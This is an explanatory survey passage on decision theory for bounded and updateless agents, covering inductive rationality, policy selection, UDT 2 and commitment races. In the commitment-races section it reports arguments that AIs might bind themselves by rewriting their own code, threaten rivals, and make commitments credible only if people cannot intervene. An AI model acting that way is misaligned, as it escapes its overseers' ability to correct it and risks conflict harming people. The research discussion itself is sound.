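The agent needs promises because average rewards can depend on when it tests each method. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list each round as its reward. One method picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tries the first method only when every number is below 0.5, the second will have a higher average. But if the first method promises the largest number on the list, the reward always matches the promise, and the agent can't reject that method for long.

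### A sure 4 against a digit of pi

Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a guaranteed 4 and a bet that pays 10 if a digit of pi is even and nothing if it is odd. On the theory's scale, the payoffs of 4, 10 and 0 become 0.4, 1 and 0. Each round uses a new digit, too far into the expansion for the agent to compute in time, and half of the digits are even.

One hypothesis recommends the sure payoff and predicts that it will be 0.4. This prediction is always correct, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often, so its own estimate must eventually be at least 0.4.

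Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't tell which digits are more likely to be even, testing this hypothesis pays 0.5 on average, and its record rises by about 0.01 per test. So the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the estimate is at least 0.5. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.5 on average. If it took the sure payoff more than a vanishing share of the time, it would earn less than that, so it learns to take the bet. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 for the bet, its record falls by about 0.4 per test, and the agent may reject it.

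Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general result for pseudorandom lotteries, which are options whose payoffs follow from computation but look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. More exactly, no method that runs within the agent's time limit can pick out an infinite set of rounds in which the payoffs average more or less than their stated means. If such an option is available every round and its mean is easy to compute, the agent eventually earns at least that mean on average. A simpler theorem shows that if the agent can easily identify an option with a guaranteed minimum payoff and compute that minimum, it eventually averages at least that much. A scheme that repeatedly extracts money from the agent must therefore fail in the long run if the agent can simply decline.

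### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and announces the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for the i-th hypothesis on the list.

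No hypothesis's wealth ever becomes negative, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the allowances handed out so far. These add up to about 24 after a million rounds, which is negligible per round. Yet each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the winning bid but losing the auction, it must have too little wealth to bid what it promises. It must therefore have lost all that allowance in tests, as coverage requires.

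This also protects the agent from the button that always gives a shock. Suppose the reward is 0.5 for leaving the button alone and 0 for a shock, and the first hypothesis on the list is "leave it alone, promise 0.5". From the second round on, this hypothesis can always bid 0.5, so any hypothesis that gets the agent to press the button must pay at least 0.5 and receives nothing. The allowances can fund fewer than 50 presses in the first million rounds, even though there are infinitely many hypotheses.

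The digits of pi show how slow the auction can be. Suppose that in round 100 the sure hypothesis is first on the list with a wealth of 1, and the hypothesis that promises 0.49 for the bet is second with a wealth of 0.7. The second wins the auction. If the digit is odd, the second hypothesis's wealth drops to 0.21, and it can't outbid the first until its allowance makes up the difference, at about round 214. If it then loses again, it has to wait until after round 1,000. While it waits, the agent takes the sure 4 unless another hypothesis takes its place.

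The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choices, it could always promise 1 and recommend an option the agent doesn't choose. The agent would then never test the hypothesis, which would violate coverage.

### Cooperation between such agents

Two of these agents playing a game against each other every round can reach a wide range of outcomes. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any combination of moves, possibly random and coordinated, that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, each agent gets at least its maximin payoff in the long run,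 provided its hypotheses include the simplest ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the maximin payoff is 1, so both agents can learn to cooperate and earn close to 3. The classical folk theorem relies on players who sacrifice something now to affect later rounds, but these agents care only about the present reward. They keep cooperating because each tests alternatives only while the other defects. Suppose both cooperate in 96% of rounds and always estimate their reward at 2. In the other 4%, one tests hypotheses while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 4 then gets 1 on every test, so its record falls by 3 each time and the agent rejects it. If the agent tested defection while the other player cooperated, it would earn 5 and learn to defect.

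In the proof, the two agents share a source of randomness so that each agent's tests coincide with the other's defections. The proof shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect two independently designed agents to cooperate. The criterion also permits mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether play converges to the standard equilibria of game theory under further conditions.

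### The two rules compared

In the evil problem, an agent using bounded inductive rationality learns to take the shiny box every time, since that guarantees $10, about twice what asymptotic decision theory earns. The agent doesn't count the $1,000 in the other box as a loss, because an option it didn't take has no reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues defend this choice against the usual standard of minimizing regret. In one of their versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always takes both has no regret but earns only 1/4, so minimizing regret here also minimizes reward.

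They also state that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This follows from the theorem on guaranteed payoffs if the predictor is right in every round, because taking one box then guarantees $1,000,000. But in agent simulates predictor, the same theorem implies that the agents learn to take both boxes. Suppose the opaque box contains $1,000,000 × q, where q is the share of past rounds in which the agent took one box. The agent can easily compute q, and taking both boxes guarantees $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. By the theorem, the agent must average at least this much, so it must take both boxes in nearly every round. As a result, q falls towards zero and the agent's payoff falls towards $1,000 per round.

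Reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action have the same trouble. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) showed that they can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that the agent follows that policy. With q held fixed, taking both boxes is always better by $1,000, so "take one box" doesn't qualify. Asymptotic decision theory succeeds here because its true embedder changes the prediction along with the choice, but it requires much more information. It needs a correct model on its list and enough feedback to learn what that model returns for strategies the agent never uses. Bounded inductive rationality needs only the reward the agent received, and none of its hypotheses has to describe the environment correctly.

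In counterfactual mugging both rules refuse, since whenever the predictor asks for money, refusing guarantees that the agent loses nothing in that round.

The guarantee for Meulemans and colleagues' idealized agents also requires that one of the hypotheses be a correct model. They note that a simple, computable way of weighting the hypotheses would be enough for accurate predictions in the long run, but the agents would still need hypothetical oracles.

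Neither of the two older rules protects an agent in any particular round. If past choices don't affect later rewards, replacing the agent's first billion choices with the worst ones available wouldn't change its long-run average. When choices do have lasting effects, the guarantee can hold but be useless. Suppose one option permanently destroys the agent's ability to get any reward, and a hypothesis recommends it with a promised reward of 1. An inductive agent may test it once. From then on, every option gives zero reward and the guaranteed minimum is also zero, so the agent satisfies both requirements.

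## Can an agent settle its policy before it has thought too long?

An agent using either learning rule refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because it already knows the digit when it decides. An agent that chose its policy earlier and kept to it could pay. But a logical inductor's first prices are too arbitrary to guide that choice, so in December 2017 Demski suggested a compromise called policy selection. The agent runs the inductor briefly, uses its current prices to choose a policy, and only then thinks at length.

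### How policy selection works

In round n, the agent has time to run the inductor for n stages. It pauses at a much earlier stage, m = f(n), where f is a slowly growing function such as log n that the designer fixes in advance. At that stage, it compares candidate policies. Each is a program that takes the later prices P_n as input and returns an action. The agent picks the policy p with the highest value of

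E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy in round x is p]

and then runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action p(P_n).

E_m is the expected value according to the prices at stage m, and U(x) is the agent's utility in round x. The formula refers to an unspecified x because n may be so large that the early market doesn't yet trade sentences about it. The agent assumes only that x is a round with f(x) = m. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, then f(n) = 19 for every round from 524,288 to 1,048,575, so the agent in effect judges policies for all these rounds at once. This should do little harm, because the chosen policy can still respond to the actual round number.

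One candidate policy, the simple conditional rule, is to take whichever action has the highest expected utility according to P_n. Another is to take one box whatever P_n implies. The agent only has to use its early beliefs to decide how to use its later ones, not to settle every detail of a decision.

The agent occasionally explores by picking a policy at random. The timing looks random at stage m, but anyone who computes further can predict it. Exploring this way solves the five-and-ten problem. It should also avoid the mistake that exploring agents made in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor computes well past stage m.

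The list of candidate policies has to grow to eventually include the best one, but it mustn't grow too fast. Suppose 1,000 policies are each worth 5, and the early estimates are off by up to 2. The policy with the highest estimate may then seem worth nearly 7. If the agent kept choosing overrated policies, a trader could profit by betting against all the policies with the highest estimates, which would correct the prices. But the trader needs time to find those policies. Demski didn't work out how slowly the list must grow, but he thought some rate would quite likely work.

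### Where an early choice helps

In the agent simulates predictor problem, suppose the predictor runs the inductor to stage 1,000 and the agent runs it to stage 1,000,000. The agent picks its policy at stage 19, before it knows the prediction, and the predictor has time to work out which policy it picked. If the predictor fills the opaque box in proportion to the probability that the agent takes only that box, the best policy is to always take only the opaque box. By stage 1,000,000 the agent knows what is in the opaque box, but it still takes only that box.

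If the predictor instead puts in the full $1,000,000 whenever that probability is at least 95%, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time. This earns about $1,000,050 on average, $50 more than always taking one box. But if the predictor stopped at stage 10, then by stage 19 the agent might already know the prediction, and would then choose both boxes.

A reply to the forum question *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes how an agent, after thinking briefly, can resolve to take one box even if it later finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both. Taking one box would make that prediction wrong, so the resolution makes the predictor less likely to predict that the agent will take both.

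In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays if working out the digit takes longer than f(n) stages and its early beliefs are otherwise sensible. At stage 19 it can't tell whether the digit is even, so it estimates that a policy of paying is worth $4,950. It can still tell even digits from odd ones later, when it has to predict a digit.

Policy selection also refuses the researcher who demands $100 million over a possible scandal, because the agent settles its policy before any message arrives.

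Demski gives another example, in which an engineer wants an agent to plant flowers but gives it some arbitrary utility function. She examines its code and switches it on only if she can predict that it will plant them. The agent loses some utility by planting flowers, but less than it would lose by never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it plants flowers for the same reason that it takes one box. But the engineer may have given it axioms about itself, or data from its sensors, that let it infer its existence at once. It would then expect planting flowers only to lower its utility. So success depends on what the agent knows at the start, as well as on f.

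Demski thinks a plausible policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than P_n assigns to the other player cooperating. This rewards the other player for cooperating, and the small increase leads two such agents towards full cooperation. The policy isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain a little by cooperating slightly less often. Demski doesn't prove that agents would settle near this policy.

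Troll Bridge is harder than counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, each round can use a later digit, so that the early beliefs still can't predict it. But Demski's argument for not crossing the bridge requires only that the early market eventually find one proof. A slower-growing f delays this, but the market still finds the proof as long as f keeps growing. If f stopped growing, the agent might never find the proof, but its poor early beliefs would also never improve. As before, the argument depends on how strongly the inductor reacts to proofs.

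### What an early choice costs

The main guarantees for logical inductors apply only in the long run, and policy selection makes an agent wait much longer to benefit from them. Suppose an inductor's beliefs become sensible at stage 100. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent doesn't use those beliefs to choose a policy until round 2^100, or about 10^30. With f(n) = log₂ log₂ n, the agent pays in counterfactual mugging even when the digit is easier to compute, but it doesn't reach stage 100 until round 2^(2^100), a number with about 4 × 10^29 digits. Demski considers this a real trade-off. To pay when the digit is easy to compute, an agent has to take seriously possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

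Changing f doesn't always help, because f separates facts only by how soon the inductor learns them, not by whether they are useful. Suppose the agent needs 30 stages to compute the digit and 200 stages to learn that the predictor is reliable. Before stage 30 it has no good reason to trust the predictor, and after stage 30 it knows the digit, so it has no good stage at which to choose a policy.

The same difficulty can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the reply in *Looking for Recommendations*, a good policy is to think for a long time and then copy the move one expects from the other player. The agent must think long enough to discover this policy, but not so long that it already knows the other player's move. The reply advises agents to think for as long as they can, but to decide how they will use their conclusions as early as they sensibly can. It gives no rule for when to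 make that decision.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the start and commit as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize such problems. He also doubted that all facts divide neatly into those an agent should use and those it should ignore. It is better to ask how the agent's action should depend on each fact, which is what a policy specifies.

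An agent's early beliefs may also be too crude for it to judge policies that depend on every later belief. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent could gain a lot from policies that depend on a few key beliefs, such as the probability that the other player will cooperate. The post doesn't settle what would make such a small set of policies sensible.

### UDT 2

An agent could decide for itself when to stop thinking, instead of having a designer fix f. Wei Dai suggested this in January 2011, in a message he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The idea, called UDT 2, came from a Prisoner's Dilemma between agent A, which has 10^100 computing steps, and agent B, which has vastly more. B is likely to simulate all of A's reasoning while working out the consequences of its own options, and once it knows A's move, it defects.

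Dai thought A should replace itself early with a program K. K simulates the two original agents and cooperates only if both replace themselves with K within a time limit. If B works out that A has adopted K, B can also prove that A will defect unless B adopts K, so B adopts it too.

Under UDT 2, an agent chooses which program to become and when. It keeps refining its estimates of logical facts and compares the available programs at regular intervals. One option is to think for another interval and then compare again. The agent stops thinking when some other option looks better.

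Two of Dai's earlier puzzles show why an agent should treat its thinking time as part of the decision. In one, a predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps and predicts that it will take both boxes unless the simulated agent chooses just one in that time. The real agent has 10^200 steps available, but if it uses them all before settling on one box, the predictor will have predicted that it takes both.

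In the other puzzle, the agent may take one of a million boxes. The predictor runs for 10^100 steps, then puts $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to choose. The agent can run for 10^50 more steps than the predictor. If it picks a box by a short calculation, the predictor can repeat the calculation and leave that box empty. The agent can still choose its policy early, but the policy should be to pick the box by a calculation too long for the predictor to finish. If the predictor can then only guess, the agent has a one in a million chance of picking the empty box.

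Demski expected UDT 2 to handle any problem that policy selection does. He thought the advantage of policy selection was that it can be defined precisely. The difference in timing is also smaller than it seems, because an agent using policy selection can choose the policy of thinking longer before it commits to anything else.

Neither method removes the need for good early beliefs. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that an agent's early beliefs must at least reflect how unreliable they are, or the agent will settle on a policy too soon. Logical induction gives essentially no guarantee that beliefs will do this after a short computation. When he reposted the idea, Dai himself wrote that he wasn't very happy with it.

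### Is there a general solution?

Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage to policy selection. The agent would use its beliefs at stage f(f(n)) to decide how to use its beliefs at stage f(n). It would then use its stage f(n) beliefs to choose a policy for acting on P_n. In round 1,000,000, the three stages would be 4, 19 and 1,000,000.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on this problem, replied that the idea was appealing and that they had tried something similar. Each additional stage gives more protection against harmful knowledge, but it also makes the agent rely more on very early beliefs, which may lead to silly decisions. The idea also leaves open how fast f should grow. Demski preferred to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. An agent that sets aside too many could give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while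 one that sets aside too few could miss chances to cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere.

Soto argued that the problem has no general solution. An agent's beliefs are poor at first because it has taken in too little information, but if it keeps thinking, it takes in too much and its beliefs become harmful. To stop thinking at the right time, it would have to know which information it needs. It could know this only if its starting beliefs happened to be right, or if it had already thought for a long time, in which case it may already have learned what it should have avoided.

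An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use, an obvious solution discussed in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024). The decision about what to use would itself depend on what the agent had learned. If it didn't, the agent would be deciding from its early beliefs after all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn a fact and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his description of such agents as scared to learn was only a caricature. His concern was that the agent has to decide in advance which facts its actions should depend on, and that no rule for deciding this works for all starting beliefs.

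Under policy selection, the agent can safely compute the digit of pi after it has adopted a policy of paying. But it must do some thinking before choosing that policy, and what it learns then is not harmless in the same way.

Another commenter proposed that an agent should keep improving its policy as it thinks, but judge every policy by a fixed standard. This would let it use later computing power without adopting later beliefs. However, if the standard is a set of poor early beliefs, a longer search may find policies that those beliefs overrate. This can also happen in policy selection when the list of candidates grows too fast.

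One commenter suggested instead that an agent update on the results of computations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay in counterfactual mugging if the predictor tossed a coin, but not if the predictor used a digit of pi that the agent had computed. The commenter liked that this approach never discourages clear thinking. He thought problems that use digits of pi would be rare, and that an agent expecting one could bind itself in advance, for instance by building another agent to face it.

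Soto replied that the agent would have to bind itself before it had thought much, so it might bind itself badly. He also cited the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp line separates mathematical from empirical information. The commenter saw no difficulty in drawing this line for an agent with a defined channel for observations. That seems right, but the line can still be arbitrary. Reading the digit from a calculator counts as observation and working it out counts as computation, so the agent would pay in one case and refuse in the other, although it knew the same fact in both. The proposal also doesn't solve the agent-simulates-predictor problem, because there the agent learns the prediction by computing it.

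*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* leans toward the same view. Demski still thought in 2019 that agents should be updateless about observations, but he had come to doubt that this made sense for logical facts. He was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

Soto's argument rules out a method that works for every set of starting beliefs, but it doesn't show that an agent must always learn something harmful before it can choose well. An agent could learn how predictors generally behave without computing the particular digit one of them will use. Soto accepts that agents might find patterns that indicate which kinds of facts are safe to learn, and that the problem may be solvable for the beliefs people actually have.

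### Restricting the problem

The 2024 series *UDT1.01*, by the forum writer Diffractor, also concludes that a general method is out of reach, but for a different reason. UDT 1.1 compares every possible policy. An agent that makes ten choices, each between two actions, and sees one of two observations after each choice can face 1,023 situations. It therefore has 2^1023 policies to compare, or about 10^308.

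No shortcut works in every environment. For any policy, one can design an environment that gives a good outcome to agents with exactly that policy and a terrible one to all other agents. If the agent might be in any of these environments, it can't find the right policy without being told. Diffractor argues that UDT 1.1 hides this difficulty by assuming that the agent's starting probabilities already contain a vast amount of information about its environment.

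The series therefore considers a narrower class of environments and aims for a good enough policy. The agent improves its choices one at a time, as in UDT 1.0, until no single change helps. It may miss improvements that require changing several choices together, but it doesn't have to compare all 10^308 policies.

According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, the agent counts a choice's effects on the future, on the past through earlier predictions, and on other ways events could have gone. A fourth term corrects for the special influence of early commitments, which the agent's later self would otherwise ignore. The series also distinguishes observations an agent can plan a response to from those it can't or didn't plan for, and Diffractor considers the second kind pervasive. A policy written as a table of responses would have no entry for them.

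Diffractor promised an algorithm in the eighth part of a ten-part series, but the series page lists only five parts. Soto mentions unpublished results by Diffractor in which updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run. These results assume that the environment contains few facts that are harmful to learn, which Soto compares to traps that can ruin an agent as it explores. If the assumption holds, an agent could learn a great deal before settling its policy, but it might have no safe way to check whether the assumption holds.

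### Learning to be updateless

An early policy also limits how the agent can use its later thinking. Demski expected that a policy would seldom need to replace itself with another that runs equally fast, because it could use P_n to work out what the other policy would do and do the same. But the agent might have chosen a policy that isn't clever enough to do this. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to change its way of deciding.

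*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions met some standard. The paper sketches basic positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. But stability alone wouldn't make an early policy good, since an agent with bad beliefs could also be stable.

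Ideally, an agent's early beliefs would allow for everything it might later discover, so that it could use them to choose a policy that responds well to each discovery. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* reports that nobody had found such beliefs. It suggests that an agent could learn to be updateless instead of relying on a fixed set of early probabilities. Theorists would specify what the agent should eventually learn to do, including the right answers to the problems that motivated updateless decision theory, and then look for a learning rule that achieves this.

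Demski didn't supply a rule, and an ordinary reward signal isn't enough. In counterfactual mugging, a learner has to count both the payouts for odd digits and the losses for even ones when it evaluates the policy of paying, even when it knows which kind of round it is in. Averaging decision theory does this, but only over a sequence of problems that someone else has chosen. An agent that learned to be updateless would have to work out for itself which rounds to evaluate together.

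## What happens when several agents all try to commit early?

Committing to a policy early can also give an agent an advantage. Suppose one driver in Chicken commits to always going straight, and the other learns this before choosing. The second driver then swerves, so the first gets 1 instead of the −0.1 it would average if neither could respond to the other. But if both drivers commit to going straight before they learn about each other, they crash and each get −10.

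An agent can predict its rival only if it reasons later than the rival in logical time. But Demski noted in 2018 that being earlier is, in a sense, better in Chicken.

### Harder decisions with less thought

According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, an updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game. It wants to announce its commitments early so that the others have to react, but it also wants to know how they will react. This strategy succeeds against agents that respond to whatever they learn. When two updateless agents meet, however, neither looks at the other's decision, and each tries to decide first. Demski calls this a race to make "the most uninformed decision".

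The decision also becomes more complicated. A driver that picks an action has two options. If its action can depend on the other driver's action, it has 2² = 4 policies. If its action can depend on which of those four policies the other driver has, it has 2⁴ = 16, and one level further up it has 2¹⁶ = 65,536. It also has less time to choose, and must choose in a way simple enough for others to predict. Demski concludes that choosing policies early is no easier to coordinate than choosing actions late. A driver could avoid the search by adopting a very simple policy such as "go straight", but if both drivers adopt that policy, they will crash.

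### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this is a general danger for consequentialists, his term for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, for example whether someone created them by making threats. He describes them as both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be worse. Each therefore gains by committing before the others learn about it. They would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing a little sooner.

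In his main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies. The first regards any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as bullying, and the second uses the Nash bargaining solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the second can't use more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $66.67 and the second $33.33, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If the first demands $66.67 and the second demands $50, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments require them to fight.

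Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this and commit to something better, because the pressure to commit early affects them before they have had time to become wise. He accepts that damaging threats are fairly rare among people, but people can't easily bind themselves, whereas an AI could do so by changing its own code. He once resolved to be updateless and was later glad he couldn't make the resolution binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an AI's commitments may be credible only if people can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control.

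A reader of *The Commitment Races problem* pointed out that Derek Parfit had described something similar in 1984. Two people who can't deceive each other share an island, and one has a bomb that would kill them both. He becomes someone who always carries out his threats, and so forces the other to work for him. She can free herself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening her would then be pointless. But one day he forgets that she has changed, demands a coconut, and blows them both up when she refuses. Parfit thought it was rational for her to acquire this disposition, but irrational to act on it by refusing him the coconut.

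Another reader objected that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't see it, so a driver who wears a blindfold gives the opponent no reason to throw out its steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is also a commitment to act on one's existing beliefs, and that it works only if the opponent sees the blindfold. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each believes the other will probably swerve.

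Wei Dai recalled a possible solution from a 2009 discussion. If an agent's decision to think less is evidence that its opponents will also think less, the agent should expect its own haste to make a crash more likely. The same reasoning leads an agent to cooperate with a copy of itself, so it is most convincing when the agents reason alike. Dai thought it would be very hard to use this reasoning to work out how long an agent should think.

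### Formal models of early commitment

*A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) cites a distinction that the economists Hamilton and Slutsky drew in 1990 between two kinds of games. In games of observable delay, players first announce when they will act, then choose what to do. In games of action commitment, a player can move early only by committing to a particular action, without knowing whether the other player is doing the same.

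If delay is observable, both drivers in Chicken would choose to act early. Each would then see that the other can't respond, so they would play the ordinary game, with an average payoff of −0.1.

With action commitment, suppose each driver can either commit to going straight or wait. A driver who waits swerves if the other has committed, and if both wait, they play the ordinary game. Let c be the probability that the other driver commits. Then

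committing yields (1 − c) × 1 − 10c = 1 − 11c

waiting yields −c − 0.1 × (1 − c)

These are equal when c is about 11%. If both drivers commit with this probability, each averages about −0.2, and they crash in about 2% of games, twice the rate without the option to commit. This assumes that both drivers know how often others commit. Kokotajlo's agents may commit before learning this, so they could crash far more often.

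*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) also distinguishes between players committing simultaneously and one committing after seeing the other's commitment, but its rules fix the order in advance. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), both players can commit to demanding anything from half to all of what they are dividing. Under certain conditions, including that the players are very patient, there is an equilibrium in which neither gains by committing to a demand strictly between half and everything. So players who choose their commitments carefully won't necessarily choose moderate ones. These models don't cover how long players think before committing.

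### Can others exploit an agent for thinking more?

In the discussion under *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, one participant argued that opponents can't exploit an updateless agent in a game of Chicken by committing to go straight. The agent swerves for a madman who always goes straight, but it can deliberately crash into an opponent who became a madman to exploit it. An opponent that foresaw this would stay sane, and the crash would never happen.

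Dai replied that the agent would have to be logically updateless, because it would have to disregard what it had proved about the opponent's move. Nobody knows how to build such an agent in general. The participant then proposed a specific rule in which the agent finds the highest utility it can prove each action guarantees, then takes the action with the highest guarantee.

In Dai's counterexample, a human plays Chicken against an agent that follows this rule and has vastly more computing power. She already knows how the agent will respond without having to simulate it, so she goes straight. The agent simulates her reasoning, proves that it will crash unless it swerves, and swerves.

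The participant accepted that the agent would swerve, but said this was because the human assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. The agent can't prove that consistency from the axioms themselves, so in this respect the human predicts the agent better than it predicts itself. Slepnev's predictor had a similar advantage over the agent that took both boxes. This explains how the human wins, but the agent still loses because it simulates her.

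Dai also noted that thinking more can hurt an agent even if nobody exploits it. The agent may become so hard to predict that others can't rely on it to cooperate.

### The loss of shared experience

Updateless agents also set aside the experience that could help them coordinate. Suppose two drivers have each seen a thousand meetings on narrow roads, and the car going uphill always went first. Each expects the other to follow this pattern, so they pass safely. An updateless driver chooses its policy using the beliefs it held before it saw any of these meetings. Its policy can depend on who is going uphill, but those beliefs gave it no more reason to expect the uphill car to go first than to expect the larger car to. If two updateless drivers settle on different rules, a small car going uphill may meet a large one coming down, and neither will yield.

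Demski compares this to moral theories in which people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their place in society. Everyone would need to be behind the same veil, but nobody can find out which veil the others chose while staying behind their own. Game theorists often assume that players start with the same probabilities. This assumption is reasonable when a single agent coordinates with itself, and it is roughly true of people who have long lived in the same world, but only because they have learned from that world.

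Agents that learn from analogous games keep this advantage. Each agent predicts what its opponent will do from how similar games ended. A simulated game has the same result for everyone who computes it, so agents that study many of the same games should form similar expectations. Agents may still study different games or end up in a bad equilibrium, but they have some evidence about which equilibrium they are in.

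This is one reason to be updateless about observations but not about computations. Such an agent would keep what it learned from simulated games but choose its policy as if it hadn't seen any real drivers. It would also resist some bullies. If an opponent throws out its steering wheel in full view, the agent can follow a policy of going straight anyway. An opponent that predicts this gains nothing by throwing out the wheel.

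But if the agent can calculate beforehand that the opponent will go straight, it swerves, as in Dai's example. An opponent could therefore win by making its decision easy to calculate. The compromise helps agents coordinate on patterns they can discover by simulation, but doesn't remove the incentive to commit early.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

An agent can also respond by making its policy depend on what the other side has committed to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reviews formal models of this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing unconditionally to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player can still gain by defecting. Mutual cooperation is stable if each player commits to cooperate only if the other makes the same commitment, but each must be able to see the other's commitment, as in the program games.

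Bargaining is harder because the players want different outcomes. Some of Kokotajlo's readers suggested adding exceptions to a commitment so that an agent could still respond to possibilities it hadn't considered. He replied that the agent would still have to decide which exceptions to allow, and when. While thinking about this, it might realize that an opponent will threaten it no matter what, and make an exception that amounts to giving in.

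Yudkowsky thought that commitment races occur only among agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another player are dividing $10, and he considers $5 each fair, but the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would average slightly less than $5 and gain nothing by demanding more than that. This policy would also make honest disagreements about fairness less costly. In the example with $100, the player who considers $50 fair would accept the demand for $66.67 almost 75% of the time, instead of always fighting.

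The policy deters a greedy demand only if the other player sees or predicts the policy before making the demand. A critic of this argument asked in 2023 why an agent should expect others to adapt to its policy when it refuses to adapt to theirs. Its opponents may also have committed without looking at others' policies. The agent also cannot assume that all capable agents will settle on the same fair policy, because even agents with the same decision theory may differ in what evidence they consider and which opponents they expect to meet.

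The critic raised a similar objection to the claim that updateless agents have no need to race. If two such agents each ignore the other's demand, they are back in simultaneous Chicken. Suppose each driver initially believes that only 5% of opponents go straight. Each expects 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so both go straight and crash, even though each chose correctly given its initial beliefs.

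Yudkowsky also proposed that each side make a series of concessions, starting with the outcome it considers fair and then offering outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. They eventually reach a deal that is inefficient but better than fighting, and neither gains by starting with a larger demand. The critic replied that a player may refuse to take part if it is confident that its opponent will otherwise back down. If the player took part, the opponent would have less to fear from a clash and might demand more. The opponent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the player had refused.

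Despite these objections, the critic expected capable agents to avoid most catastrophic conflicts, partly because more kinds of opponents accept fair demands. Kokotajlo also became fairly optimistic, noting that an agent has a strong incentive to bully only if it expects its opponents to give in. If many would resist, bullying mostly leads to fights. Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and thought the best available policy might be to race as cleverly as possible.

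Other proposals would change how agents commit. Under one protocol, all commitments remain provisional for a fixed period, and each agent then decides whether to make its own binding, depending on what the others have decided. This requires everyone to follow the protocol and see the others' commitments. Its designer acknowledged that it could start new races.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued instead that an agent could resist influence by refusing to simulate the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

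Kokotajlo suggested that an agent keep thinking but put off considering what hostile agents might do until it has found a good way to bargain. The agent doesn't need to see other agents' commitments to do this, but it has to know which thoughts to avoid. Soto raised the same difficulty about choosing when to stop thinking.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits early may be unaware of a possibility, like someone who starts a board game without knowing one of its rules. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that an agent should revise its policy when it discovers such a possibility, rather than keep its old policy as a closed-minded agent would. The agent works out what initial probability it should have given the possibility, and then follows the policy that would have been best from the start given that probability.

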